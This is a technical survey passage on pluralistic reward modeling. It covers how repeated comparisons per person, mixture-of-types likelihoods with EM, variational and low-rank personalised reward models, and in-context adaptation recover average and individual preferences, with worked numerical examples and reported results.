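The construction of the two populations starts with the polynomial of degree d that best approximates the log odds of p. By a theorem of Chebyshev, its largest error occurs at d + 2 or more points, where the polynomial is alternately above and below the log odds curve. Placing groups of people at these points and at their mirror images, with suitable weights, gives two populations whose moments match up to order d. Any polynomial of degree d therefore has the same average in both populations, but the log odds do not, because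 the approximation errors all add up in the same direction. The two populations' average log odds have equal size and opposite signs.

With β = 1, this argument shows that one or two answers per person cannot reliably resolve a difference in average utility smaller than 0.0098, and three or four cannot reliably resolve one smaller than 0.00035. Both limits are small, so a few repeated comparisons per person help a lot when preferences are weak.

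Strong preferences take many more repeated comparisons to estimate than weak ones. In the running example the largest gap is 3 units, which corresponds to β = 3 on Aiyer and Shao's scale. Each repeat multiplies the bound on the harmonic estimator's error by roughly σ(β), which is 0.731 for β = 1 and 0.953 for β = 3. Halving this bound takes about two more repeats when β = 1 and about fourteen when β = 3. Someone who picks A 95% of the time gives nearly the same record as someone who picks it 99% of the time, although their utility gaps are 3 and 4.6.

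### The harmonic estimator on the running example

With unlimited people, the harmonic estimator gives these values for the average gap between A and B, which is really 0.2:

| Repeats per person | Estimated average gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.052 |
| 2 | −0.078 |
| 3 | −0.078 |
| 4 | −0.065 |
| 6 | −0.028 |
| 7 | −0.008 |
| 8 | +0.010 |
| 20 | +0.134 |
| 50 | +0.192 |

With one answer per person, the estimate is A's share of the votes minus B's. A second answer from each person makes the estimate worse, and its sign is wrong until each person has given eight. The early terms of the series include most of the majority's mild preference for B but only part of the minority's strong preference for A.

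Stopping at eight repeats per person would also increase the total number of comparisons needed. The estimate is then so close to zero that about 116,000 people would have to answer before it exceeded two standard errors, making about 930,000 comparisons in total. With twenty repeats, about 750 people making 15,000 comparisons would be enough.

### Simulated rankings and the Arena data

Aiyer and Shao compared the four methods on a simulated population ranking five language models. Two of the models had nearly equal average utility, but people disagreed strongly about them. The researchers tried a fixed list of repeat counts and, for each method, recorded the first count at which its expected scores put the models in the right order.

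| Smallest difference in average utility | Cut-off estimates, averaged | Lookup table | Harmonic | Randomised: limit (average used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 (1.00) |
| 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 4 (1.84) |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 8 (2.14) |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 12 (2.24) |

The jump from 1 to 512 in the first method comes from a near tie. At a difference of 0.02, a simple vote count puts the two close models in the right order by a margin of only 0.0002 in expected score. At 0.015, it puts them in the wrong order, and the method needs hundreds of repeats to reduce its bias. The amount of disagreement also mattered. With the difference held at 0.015, one answer was enough for every method except the lookup table until the researchers replaced more than 70% of a uniform population with people of strongly opposed tastes.

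For a more realistic test, the researchers sorted the prompts from about 140,000 Arena votes into 30 clusters and fitted separate Bradley–Terry scores in each. They then adjusted the scores of five models so that their average utilities were exactly 0.005 apart. With the clusters at their natural frequencies, one comparison was enough to rank the models correctly. When the researchers reweighted the clusters specifically to mislead the averaged cut-off estimates, that method needed 96 repeats, while the harmonic estimator needed four. In this dataset, as in the Pew surveys, a reversal had to be deliberately constructed. However, the clusters capture differences between topics rather than between people, and people asking about the same topic could disagree more.

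The last experiment fixed the limit at 32 repeats and varied the amount of data. On the reweighted Arena population, the harmonic estimator recovered the full ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 sampled cases, or 3.2 million comparisons. The randomised estimator needed a million cases to reach 64%, but it used fewer comparisons in total because each case required about 2.3. The randomised estimator therefore suits a website whose visitors seldom answer more than twice. The averaged cut-off estimates recovered the full ranking in 3% of simulations with 100,000 cases and in none with a million, because they converged on the wrong ranking as the data grew.

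### One choice among three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) seem to contradict all this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They argue that binary comparisons are fundamentally insufficient for learning how preferences vary, and that developers should ask people to choose among three responses.

In their model, a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its known features, such as relevance and style, and the weights differ from person to person. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the opposite weights. For any two responses, if people in one half pick the first with probability p, people in the other half pick it with probability 1 − p. Each response therefore gets 50% of the vote on average, however strongly people care about the features, and the result would be the same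 if nobody cared about them.

Adding a third response can distinguish people who disagree from people who are indifferent, even when pairwise votes cannot. For example, three responses might score 1, 0 and −1 on a single feature, which half of the people weight at 2 and the other half at −2. If the chance of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its utility, as in the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model, every pairwise vote is still 50%. But only 11.7% of people choose the middle response from all three, compared with 33.3% if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an econometric theorem showing that one such choice per person can determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the features vary enough, including near zero, that people's weights are independent of which responses they see, and that the distribution does not have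 extremely heavy tails.

The counterexample uses one comparison per person, whereas the positive results for binary comparisons all use several linked answers. A choice among three also gives linked answers, since someone who picks X from X, Y and Z has ranked X above both Y and Z. Chidambaram and colleagues say the failure applies to any finite number of binary answers per person, but their proof covers only one. The counterexample no longer works with a second answer, because if everyone twice compared the responses that score 1 and 0, 79% would repeat their choice, compared with 50% in an indifferent population.

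Two binary answers per person are enough under the conditions of their own theorem. Single comparisons determine the odd moments of the weights, because the logistic function minus one half is odd, and products of two answers by the same person determine the even moments. Across the population, the two answers must cover many different pairs of responses, which the assumption of shared features links together. Aiyer and Shao don't make this assumption, so no fixed number of repeats is enough for every ε in their setting. The rule that two types need three answers falls between these results because it assumes nothing about features but limits the number of types.

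Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied comparisons from one person can determine that person's weights without data from anyone else. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, so they consider this impractical for realistic reward models.

In practice, the gain from a third option was modest. The experiment simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one answer per user, and fitted a mixture of types to the answers. For the two opposites, models trained on three-way choices predicted preferences with 58.4% accuracy each, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% for models trained on pairs. For the third personality, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the correct type labels and much more data reached 76.0% and 77.3% on the opposites, so most of the accuracy gap remained despite the guarantee, which holds with unlimited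 users.

### Do people answer independently the second time?

Saravanan and colleagues, like Aiyer and Shao, assume that a person's repeated answers are independent once one knows that person's preferences. If people remember their earlier answers and copy them, this assumption fails and tastes look more varied than they are. In the uniform crowd, everyone picks A with probability 0.474. If people copied their first answer 39% of the time, 32.3% of them would pick A twice, the same share as in the split population. A developer would then conclude that tastes differ widely, even though everyone has the same tastes.

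Evidence on repeated judgements of AI responses is thin. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This rate would be expected if people independently picked their favoured response 80% of the time, or if they picked it 70% of the time and copied about a quarter of their answers from memory. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. However, similarity is a less personal judgement than preference, so people may judge it more consistently.

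A delay between answers makes memory less of a problem, and reversing the order of the responses prevents a habit of picking the left-hand one from being mistaken for a stable preference. Three answers per person also make it possible to partly check whether the answers are independent. If they are, the sequences AAB, ABA and BAA should be equally common across the population. People who tend to copy their previous answer will produce too few ABAs. However, people who remember and repeat every answer will pass the check, because their answers look the same as those of people with very strong preferences.

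## Losses built on the joint likelihood of a person's answers

One person's answers are independent only given that person's preferences, which nobody observes. A loss function can get round this by computing how probable all the answers would be for each type of person, and then averaging over the types. With K types, each with its own reward model rₖ and a share ηₖ of the population, the loss is

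L = − Σᵢ log Σₖ ηₖ Πⱼ σ( rₖ(xᵢⱼ, y⁺ᵢⱼ) − rₖ(xᵢⱼ, y⁻ᵢⱼ) ),

where i runs over people and j over the comparisons that person i made. The quantity inside the logarithm is the joint likelihood of that person's answers.

### Why the product comes before the average

A loss could instead average over the types separately for each comparison:

− Σᵢ Σⱼ log Σₖ ηₖ σ( rₖ(xᵢⱼ, y⁺ᵢⱼ) − rₖ(xᵢⱼ, y⁻ᵢⱼ) ).

This version still has several reward models, but it treats each answer as if a new person had given it. In the running example, it calculates the probability that a person picks A twice as 0.225 instead of the correct 0.323. It therefore belongs to the class of losses that Shirali and colleagues proved cannot reliably recover average utility.

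Suppose 100 people from the running example each compare A and B twice. On average, the logarithm of the joint likelihood is 8 higher for the true population than for the nearly indifferent crowd, so the answers are typically about 2,800 times as probable under the true population. If the loss averages each comparison separately, the two populations always get the same loss.

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) appears to average over types separately for each comparison. Its training procedure draws batches of single comparisons and computes type probabilities for each one, and the records it describes don't identify the annotator. The separate and joint losses are identical when every person has given only one answer.

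Economists use the same likelihood to study what people buy. Their mixed logit model, also known as a random coefficients logit, is the weighted-feature model from the previous section, with weights w that vary between buyers with density f(w). Chidambaram and colleagues trace the model to two studies of the car market from 1980, one by Boyd and Mellman and the other by Cardell and Dunbar. If each buyer makes several choices, the joint likelihood for buyer i is

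∫ Πⱼ P(choice j of buyer i | w) f(w) dw,

with the product inside the integral because the same weights lie behind all of the buyer's choices. A mixture of K types is the special case in which f puts all its mass on K points. Reward models also drop the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of known features.

### Expectation–maximisation for a mixture of reward models

The logarithm of a sum does not split into a separate loss for each type, so the reward models cannot be trained independently. Expectation–maximisation (EM) solves this by alternating between two steps.

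1. In the E-step, the current reward models give the probability that person i belongs to type k, by Bayes' rule: γᵢₖ = ηₖ Πⱼ Pₖ(answer j of person i) / Σₗ ηₗ Πⱼ Pₗ(answer j of person i).
2. In the M-step, each share ηₖ becomes the average of γᵢₖ over all people. Each reward model then trains on everyone's comparisons with the usual pooled loss, in which person i's comparisons have weight γᵢₖ.

If the M-step finds the best fit each time, the joint likelihood never falls from one round to the next.

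The E-step formula contains no term for the prompts because, as Chidambaram and colleagues show, such terms cancel if prompts are assigned to annotators at random, regardless of the annotator's type. On a public website, where visitors write their own prompts, a prompt may be evidence about the visitor's type.

In the running example, a member of the minority picks A twice with probability 0.953², and a member of the majority does so with probability 0.269². Multiplying by the group sizes gives 0.3 × 0.953² = 0.272 and 0.7 × 0.269² = 0.051, so someone who has picked A twice belongs to the minority with probability 0.272 / (0.272 + 0.051) = 0.84.

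| Two answers | Share of people | Probability of belonging to the minority |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 32.3% | 0.84 |
| A once, B once | 30.2% | 0.09 |
| B both times | 37.5% | 0.002 |

In the M-step, the comparisons of someone who picked A twice have weight 0.84 in the minority's reward model and 0.16 in the majority's. Assigning each person entirely to the more probable type would instead leave only people who picked A twice in the minority group, so the minority's preference for A would appear infinitely strong. The majority group would have picked A 22% of the time, so its estimated preference for B would be 1.25 units instead of 1.

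Annotators in the Reddit data gave an average of 3,750 answers each. The product of that many probabilities near one half is too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so programs add logarithms instead. Long records also push γ misleadingly close to 0 or 1, even for a person who resembles none of the K types. This happens because the model assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one type, and small differences in fit accumulate over thousands of answers.

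### Starting points and local optima

EM improves on its starting point but can stop at a poor solution. If two reward models start out identical, every person's answers are equally probable under both, so both models receive the same training and stay identical. In the running example, each would end up scoring A 0.104 below B, as with the pooled loss. Chidambaram and colleagues make the models differ from the start by first clustering the annotators with K-means, but they acknowledge that their method is still sensitive to the starting point and may converge to a saddle point.

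Even a good optimiser can't recover the correct average utility if each person gives too few answers. Suppose everyone in the running example answers twice, the number of people is unlimited, and EM starts with two equally common types, one preferring A by 0.5 units and the other preferring B by 0.5 units. After one round, the preferences are 0.57 units for A and 0.77 for B. EM converges to a population in which 49% of people prefer A by about 1.36 units and 51% prefer B by about 1.59. This population reproduces the frequency of every pair of answers exactly, but its average utility favours B by 0.15, while the true average favours A by 0.2.

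Identifying two types requires at least three answers per person, so many populations fit the data equally well here, and the starting point determines which one EM reaches. The error doesn't come from a poor local optimum, because no other solution has a higher likelihood.

### EM-DPO on simulated survey respondents

In EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues apply this procedure to K copies of a language model instead of K reward models. As in ordinary DPO, the score of a response is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained copy and its probability under the original model. The E-step multiplies the probabilities of all the answers from one annotator, so the product is a true joint likelihood.

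Their main test used survey data from four countries. They simulated 1,500 people for training, 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. They drew each person's answers to 32 questions from the distribution of real answers in that person's country, and used a different answer, chosen at random, as the rejected response. They ran five rounds of EM on a model with seven billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on new simulated respondents, in per cent.

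| Training method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| K-means clusters, one DPO model each | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| One DPO model for each true country | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

EM-DPO beats the single model by 0.5 percentage points on average. Even knowing each person's country adds only one point, so this test leaves little room for any clustering method to improve on the single model. The settings list 256 evaluation examples. If each figure in the table was computed from that many, its standard error is nearly three points, about as large as EM-DPO's biggest gain.

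The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses grew more clearly, from 1.19 to 1.62 for Pakistan and by similar proportions elsewhere. However, a wider gap only means that the model is more confident, not that it ranks more pairs correctly.

For each country, the researchers used whichever trained model had the widest average gap on that country's evaluation data. The experiment therefore shows that the set contains a suitable model for each group, but it doesn't test whether EM-DPO can identify which model suits a new person.

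That depends on how much the types differ. The two types in the running example are easy to tell apart. If their preferences are already known, the best guess about a person's type is right 80% of the time after one answer, 92% after two and 95% after three. If two equally common types instead picked A with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the best guess would be right only 73% of the time even after ten answers.

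The number of types, K, is also uncertain. Chidambaram and colleagues chose it using validation data from every group, but a developer who did not know the groups could not collect such data in the same way. The score gap levelled off at four types, while accuracy showed no trend. They also used four types for their second dataset, although it contained only three simulated personalities. Each extra type needs another copy of the model, so memory use grows in proportion to K.

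### MoPLEx and mixtures of rankings

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the hidden type to each ranking rather than to each person. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response in the whole set, then of the best of those left, and so on. At each stage, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its score. A ranking of four responses therefore contains three linked choices, and the E-step multiplies their probabilities.

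Rankings of fewer than 2k responses do not, in general, determine a mixture of k types. In a synthetic test, a model trained on pairs did little better than chance at identifying which of three or four clusters a ranking came from, even with 100,000 rankings. MoPLEx therefore lengthens each ranking by adding responses from the original language model below all those the annotator ranked. In a check on one dataset, more than 81% of the added responses scored below the existing ones. But no annotator has judged the added responses, so ranking them last is an assumption rather than evidence about what people want.

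To reduce computation, MoPLEx runs the full model on only a few of the responses and estimates the other scores from gradients. It represents each type with a small set of adapter weights on a shared model. Four types add 13.5% to the number of parameters, and twelve add 40.5%.

The first dataset, UltraFeedback, had four responses to each prompt, ranked separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each criterion counted as a type. The second, Persona, had pairs of responses judged from the point of view of 12 demographic profiles. Random guessing would identify the type 25% of the time on UltraFeedback and 8.3% on Persona. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

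| Method | Type, UltraFeedback | Type, Persona | Order of responses, UltraFeedback | Order of responses, Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | – | – | 58.2 | 57.7 |
| EM-DPO | 26.9 | 18.3 | 59.3 | 49.6 |
| MoPLEx | 70.9 | 57.1 | 75.0 | 76.4 |

The data format records rankings but not which annotator gave them, so EM-DPO apparently could not multiply the likelihoods of a person's answers across prompts, which is its main advantage. These results therefore do not show that EM-DPO fails when it has several answers from each person.

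The 57.1% accuracy on Persona is too high to come from the annotators' choices alone. A comparison has two possible outcomes, and a method can guess only one profile for each. If 12 profiles are equally common and all see the same kinds of prompts and responses, no method can identify the right one from a single comparison more than 2/12 = 16.7% of the time. The higher accuracy suggests that the prompts or responses themselves contained information about the profile. The figures for ordering responses should also be read with caution, because Li and colleagues appear to use each test ranking to infer its type and then use that type's model to predict the same ranking.

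On UltraFeedback, the mixture contributed more to accuracy in ordering responses than the longer rankings did. Replacing the mixture with a single model lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 65.5%, while leaving out the generated responses, which make the rankings longer, lowered it from 75.0% to 70.7%.

Swapping the names of two types leaves the likelihood unchanged, so "type 1" in one training run may be "type 3" in the next. Li and colleagues therefore scored the fitted clusters after matching them to the true ones in the way that gave the best agreement. The naming does not affect predictions within a run, but a developer who averaged the reward for type 1 over several runs could be mixing the preferences of different groups.

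### Variational preference learning

People's tastes may not fall into a few types. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the type with a hidden vector z, a list of numbers that can describe a continuous range of tastes. An encoder network reads a person's comparisons and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in z. The reward model takes z as an input alongside the prompt and response. Adapting to a new person requires only some of their comparisons and no retraining.

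The exact joint likelihood would require averaging over every possible z, which is too expensive for a neural network. Variational preference learning instead minimises a loss that Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write, in effect, as

L = − Σᵢ { E[ Σⱼ log σ( r(xᵢⱼ, y⁺ᵢⱼ, z) − r(xᵢⱼ, y⁻ᵢⱼ, z) ) ] − λ · KL( qᵢ ‖ N(0, I) ) }.

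Here qᵢ is the distribution that the encoder outputs for person i, and the expectation E is over values of z drawn from qᵢ. The first term measures how well the reward model explains the person's answers given those values. The program draws z by adding the mean of qᵢ to its standard deviation times random noise, which lets gradients flow back into the encoder.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between qᵢ and a standard normal distribution, the assumed distribution of tastes in the population. Each number in z, with mean μ and variance s², contributes ½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²). This is zero when μ = 0 and s² = 1 and positive otherwise, so the term penalizes any difference between qᵢ and the population distribution. Without this penalty, the encoder could copy into z the answers that the reward model is supposed to predict.

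The running example shows the trade-off if we restrict z to two values, one for each type, and replace the normal distribution with the population shares. With λ = 1, the terms for someone who picked A twice are as follows.

| Probability the encoder gives to the minority | Expected log-probability of the answers | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (the population share) | −1.87 | 0 | −1.87 |
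| 0.84 | −0.49 | 0.64 | −1.13 |
| 1.00 | −0.10 | 1.20 | −1.30 |

The highest value is −1.13, the logarithm of the joint likelihood 0.323, and it occurs only when the encoder outputs the probability given by Bayes' rule. With λ = 1, minimising the loss therefore maximises a lower bound on the joint likelihood, and the bound is exact when the encoder's output matches Bayes' rule.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method first on simulated control tasks where users wanted different things from the same system, and then on language models. They also used the encoder's uncertainty about a user to choose informative questions. Later work found that results on simple data did not hold for more varied text.

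### When the hidden vector has no effect

A model can lower this loss without learning how people differ. If the encoder gives the same output for everyone, the penalty is zero, and the reward model can still learn what most people prefer from the text alone. In work on variational methods, this is called posterior collapse. Kim and Kim found it when they trained the method on data with four simulated types of annotator, based on GPT-4's ratings of responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness.

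None of the numbers in z varied noticeably from person to person in any of the tests, which used two language models and three penalty weights. Accuracy was between 56.9% and 57.3%, compared with 57.1% and 57.4% for ordinary reward models, so the personalised model had become a pooled one.

Weakening the penalty did not prevent collapse. On a version with two types, both language models collapsed at the smallest weight tested but not at the next smallest. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy feedback makes the encoder's output unreliable early in training, and that the reward model therefore learns to ignore it.

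A hidden vector z can vary between people without being useful. In one run with two types, 88% of the numbers in z varied, but accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for an ordinary reward model. A more direct check is to replace each person's z with random noise and see whether the predictions get worse.

Kim and Kim's remedy pairs each annotator with an imaginary one who makes the opposite choice in every comparison. In a run that had not collapsed, they noticed that reversing the choices flipped the sign of the encoder's mean and left the variance almost unchanged. They add a loss term that rewards this pattern. An encoder that gives the same non-zero mean for everyone cannot satisfy the term, because opposite answers must produce means of opposite sign. Together with a more flexible distribution for z and a changed reward network, the new term raised accuracy on the four-type data to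 61.5–62.5%, and 77–96% of the numbers in z now varied between people.

### Two annotators recovered without identifiers

An experiment in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) seems to show that linked answers are unnecessary. It simulated two annotators who compared coffees at different temperatures. One liked iced coffee and gave 40% of the answers, and the other liked hot coffee and gave 60%. The data did not record who gave each answer. When a model assumed that all the answers came from a single annotator, it learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked.

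The researchers then trained a mixture of two models, taking the average separately for each comparison. They added a little random noise to the starting weights so that the two models would not stay identical. The mixture recovered both annotators' preferences.

This is consistent with the earlier results, because the experiment had many responses and made strong assumptions about how their vote shares are related. Two Bradley–Terry types with N responses have 2N − 1 unknowns, which are N − 1 utility differences for each type and one group size. The anonymous votes provide N(N − 1)/2 shares, one for each pair. Two responses give one share for three unknowns, while five give ten shares for nine unknowns. With five responses, the votes may therefore determine both types, though having more shares than unknowns doesn't guarantee it.

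Dumoulin and colleagues also gave the model the right number of annotators and the exact rule by which they chose. Temperature is a single number, and 32,768 comparisons covered its range densely, so the model could learn how any two temperatures compared. The annotators also differed in how common and how picky they were, which helped the model tell them apart. If they had been equally common and had opposite utilities, every vote would have split evenly, as in Chidambaram and colleagues' counterexample, and no method could have separated them.

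The approach failed when the researchers tried it on text. They simulated one annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones, again with 32,768 comparisons, but the space of possible sentences was far too large for the comparisons to cover. They suggest giving each annotator an identifier and making the reward model's predictions depend on it.

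## Fitting a reward for each person from shared parts

Annotator identifiers let a developer fit a reward for each person instead of assigning everyone to one of a few types. The simplest way would be to train a separate reward model on each person's comparisons, but most people make far too few to train one.

### Why separate models fail

If someone compares A with B d times and picks A every time, the loss for an estimated utility gap g is d · log(1 + e⁻ᵍ). This loss keeps falling as g rises, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Unanimous records like this are common. In the running example, a member of the minority has a true gap of 3, so they pick A five times in a row with probability 0.78 and twenty times in a row with probability 0.38.

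Spreading the answers over different pairs does not help. A reward model usually computes its score from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and response. In several of the tests below, the embedding has 4,096 numbers. If a person's reward is a weighted sum of them, four comparisons must determine 4,096 weights. Unless the comparisons largely repeat one another, some set of weights predicts all four answers correctly, whatever they were, and multiplying those weights by a large number drives the loss towards zero. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the person has consistent tastes. Even with only two features, half the time some set of weights would perfectly fit four answers chosen by coin toss.

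Penalizing estimates for being far from the population average keeps them finite. With an average gap of 0.2 and a penalty strength set by the population variance of 3.36, a person's estimated gap would be 1.72 after three choices of A and 2.58 after ten. But the average and variance have to come from other people's answers, and a real reward model needs such information for every prompt. The methods below use everyone's comparisons to learn a few ways in which tastes vary, and each person's own comparisons to estimate how these apply to that person.

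### Weights on common reward functions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, borrow an idea from recommender systems, which predict what someone will like from the ratings of people with overlapping tastes. One network outputs B scores for each response, R₁ to R_B, and each person has B weights:

rᵢ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵢₖ Rₖ(x, y), with wᵢₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wᵢₖ = 1.

Training fits the common functions and everyone's weights together by minimising

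L = Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ log( 1 + exp( rᵢ(xᵢⱼ, y⁻ᵢⱼ) − rᵢ(xᵢⱼ, y⁺ᵢⱼ) ) ),

where nᵢ is the number of comparisons that person i made. Dividing by nᵢ gives everyone the same influence, however many answers they gave. In the experiments, the common functions are a single linear layer on top of a frozen embedding.

LoRe requires each person's weights to be positive and add up to 1, so unanimous answers no longer make a person's estimate infinite. The estimate can still be overconfident. Suppose one common function values A one unit less than B and the other values it three units more. A person with weight w on the second function has a gap of 4w − 1. If that person picks A once, the loss is lowest at w = 1, so the estimated gap is 3 and the model predicts another choice of A with probability 0.953. The correct probability is 0.681, because many people who pick A once belong to the majority, which prefers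 B. The joint likelihood avoids this overconfidence by averaging over the types a person might belong to, whereas LoRe chooses the single set of weights that fits best.

The limit on the weights also doesn't stop the shared functions from growing. If each person made only one comparison, between A and B, training could assign one function to everyone who picked A and the other to everyone who picked B, then keep strengthening both preferences. LoRe needs people who judge several different pairs, so that one set of weights has to account for all of a person's answers.

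### Ideal points and prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from an older model in psychology, in which each person has an ideal point and values a response less the further it lies from that point. A person's utility is

uᵢ(x, y) = −‖ f(x, y) − f(aᵢ) ‖², where aᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ pₖ.

The network f maps responses into a space where less similar responses are farther apart. Each person's ideal point aᵢ is a weighted average of K shared prototypes, p₁ to p_K, and the weights are again positive and add up to 1. An ideal point suits the reader who likes medium-length summaries, because utility falls when a summary is shorter or longer than the ideal length.

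Expanding the square shows that the two methods are similar. The term ‖f(aᵢ)‖² is the same for both responses, so it cancels in any comparison and leaves −‖f(x, y)‖² + 2 f(x, y) · f(aᵢ). If f is linear, this is one reward that everybody shares plus a weighted sum of K others. PAL also has a second version, which replaces the ideal point with a weighted average of K functions of the prompt. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their own model.

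Neither method can represent a person who falls outside the range of the shared parts. If the common functions put A's advantage over B at −1 and 3, the estimate for someone who values A five units less than B can't go below −1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the PAL paper and suggest adding new prototypes as new users arrive.

### A learned starting point

Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling, also gives each person weights on common reward functions φ₁ to φ_K, but leaves the weights unconstrained. It prevents extreme estimates by starting everyone at the same weights w₀ and moving them only a short way. Training divides each person's comparisons into a small support set and a larger query set, and alternates between two loops.

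1. The inner loop adapts the weights to one person with a gradient step on the support set: wᵢ = w₀ − α ∇L_support(w₀).
2. The outer loop measures how well the adapted weights predict the same person's query set, and improves the starting point accordingly: w₀ ← w₀ − β ∇ Σᵢ L_query(wᵢ), where the gradient is with respect to w₀. It updates the functions φₖ in the same way.

The outer gradient passes through the inner step, so training favours starting points and reward functions from which a few of a person's comparisons are enough to improve predictions about the rest. The full method also gives more weight to people whose answers are hard to fit.

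With the two functions from the LoRe example and starting weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the initial gap is 0.2 and the predicted probability of A is 0.550. If a new person picks A, an inner step with α = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.655 and 0.435. The gap becomes 0.65 and the probability 0.657, close to the correct 0.681. If the person picks B instead, the probability falls to 0.413, but the correct value is 0.287. The outer loop can make adaptation stronger by enlarging the functions and shrinking the starting weights, which leaves the initial scores unchanged but makes each step change them more.

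Cai and colleagues use two reward functions and one inner step, with 10% of each person's training comparisons as the support set. For someone with fewer than ten comparisons, the support set probably contains no more than one.

### How many answers theory asks for

Shared structure reduces the number of comparisons needed from each person, which otherwise grows with the number of features. In the PAL paper, Chen and colleagues analyse a linear version of their model with embeddings of D numbers, K prototypes, and N people who each make m comparisons. The excess loss is the amount by which the fitted model's expected loss exceeds the best that the model could achieve. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

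√( (D² + KD + KN) / (N·m) )

for people in the training data. Once N is at least about D², this reduces to √(K/m). The number of comparisons each person must make then grows with K, the number of prototypes, whereas the earlier result without prototypes requires a number that grows with D. For a new person, the bound is

√( (D² + DK²) / N ) + √( K/m ).

The first term is the error in the shared parts, which only more people can reduce. The second is the error in the new person's weights, and halving it takes four times as many answers.

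These bounds give no useful guarantee for current datasets. With D = 4,096, D² is about 17 million people, while the filtered PRISM data contain 1,287. With two prototypes and four answers, √(K/m) is 0.71, and the theorem scales the loss to lie between 0 and 1. Actual errors can be much smaller than an upper bound, and in the PAL simulations about 40 comparisons were enough to predict a new person's choices nearly as well as those of people in the training data.

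### Refitting the weights for a new person

To adapt LoRe or PAL to someone new, a developer freezes the shared parts and minimises the same loss over that person's weights alone. *LoRe* fits each person separately. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) fits the weights for LoRe, PAL and a similar method, PReF, using gradient descent or logistic regression with a penalty. Meta Reward Modeling takes one or a few gradient steps from w₀. All of these take little compute, since the system stores only a handful of numbers per person.

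A single best set of weights doesn't show how uncertain it is. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a probability distribution over the weights and use its mean. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain a true weight 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The simulated people followed the choice model and distribution of tastes that the method assumed, so real people could be less predictable.

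*PerSPL* (2026) supplements a person's few comparisons with responses that nobody has judged. It fits a reward to the comparisons, uses that reward to label a shared pool of responses, and then trains on both the comparisons and the labelled responses. Scores can't be compared directly across prompts because comparisons leave each prompt's zero point arbitrary, so *PerSPL* first subtracts each pair's average score.

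### Reading the comparisons in context

A transformer can also take a person's earlier comparisons as part of its input and adapt without any refitting. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a one-layer version with simplified attention. Its estimate of the utility gap in a new comparison q is

(1/N) Σⱼ zⱼ · dⱼᵀ U d_q.

Here dⱼ is the difference between the features of the two responses in earlier comparison j, zⱼ is +1 or −1 depending on which response the person chose, and U is a matrix learned in training. Each earlier answer acts as a vote on the new comparison, weighted by how similar the two comparisons are.

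Sun and colleagues prove that this model can remain wrong about a person even with unlimited answers from them. In the running example, if everyone compares A with B many times, the average of z approaches −0.462 for the majority and 0.905 for the minority. To turn these into the true gaps of −1 and 3, U would have to be 2.16 for the majority and 3.31 for the minority, but everyone shares a single U. Training sets U to about 2.57, which gives gaps of −1.19 and 2.33. Their population average is −0.13, which puts A and B in the wrong order.

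The paper calls this a fundamental limit of binary answers, which is more than the proof shows. The average votes do determine a person's weights as long as the features vary in every direction, and ordinary maximum likelihood recovers them. The obstacle is that a linear map cannot invert the logistic function, though a deeper network might. In a synthetic test, however, GPT-2, a standard transformer, was 92.5% accurate for people like those in its training data but only 69.4% accurate for people whose weights came from a different distribution.

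Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In a standard model of decision-making, people choose faster when their preference is stronger, and the average of z divided by the average response time is proportional to the utility gap. Adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on the unfamiliar people to 87.5%, but lowered it to 90.5% on the familiar ones. In a real food-choice experiment with 42 people, it raised accuracy for held-out people from 63.1% to 70.5%, given 16 earlier choices. The theory averages the times over several annotators with the same preferences. The method would be harder to apply to chatbot responses, because reading time has little to do with the strength of a preference.

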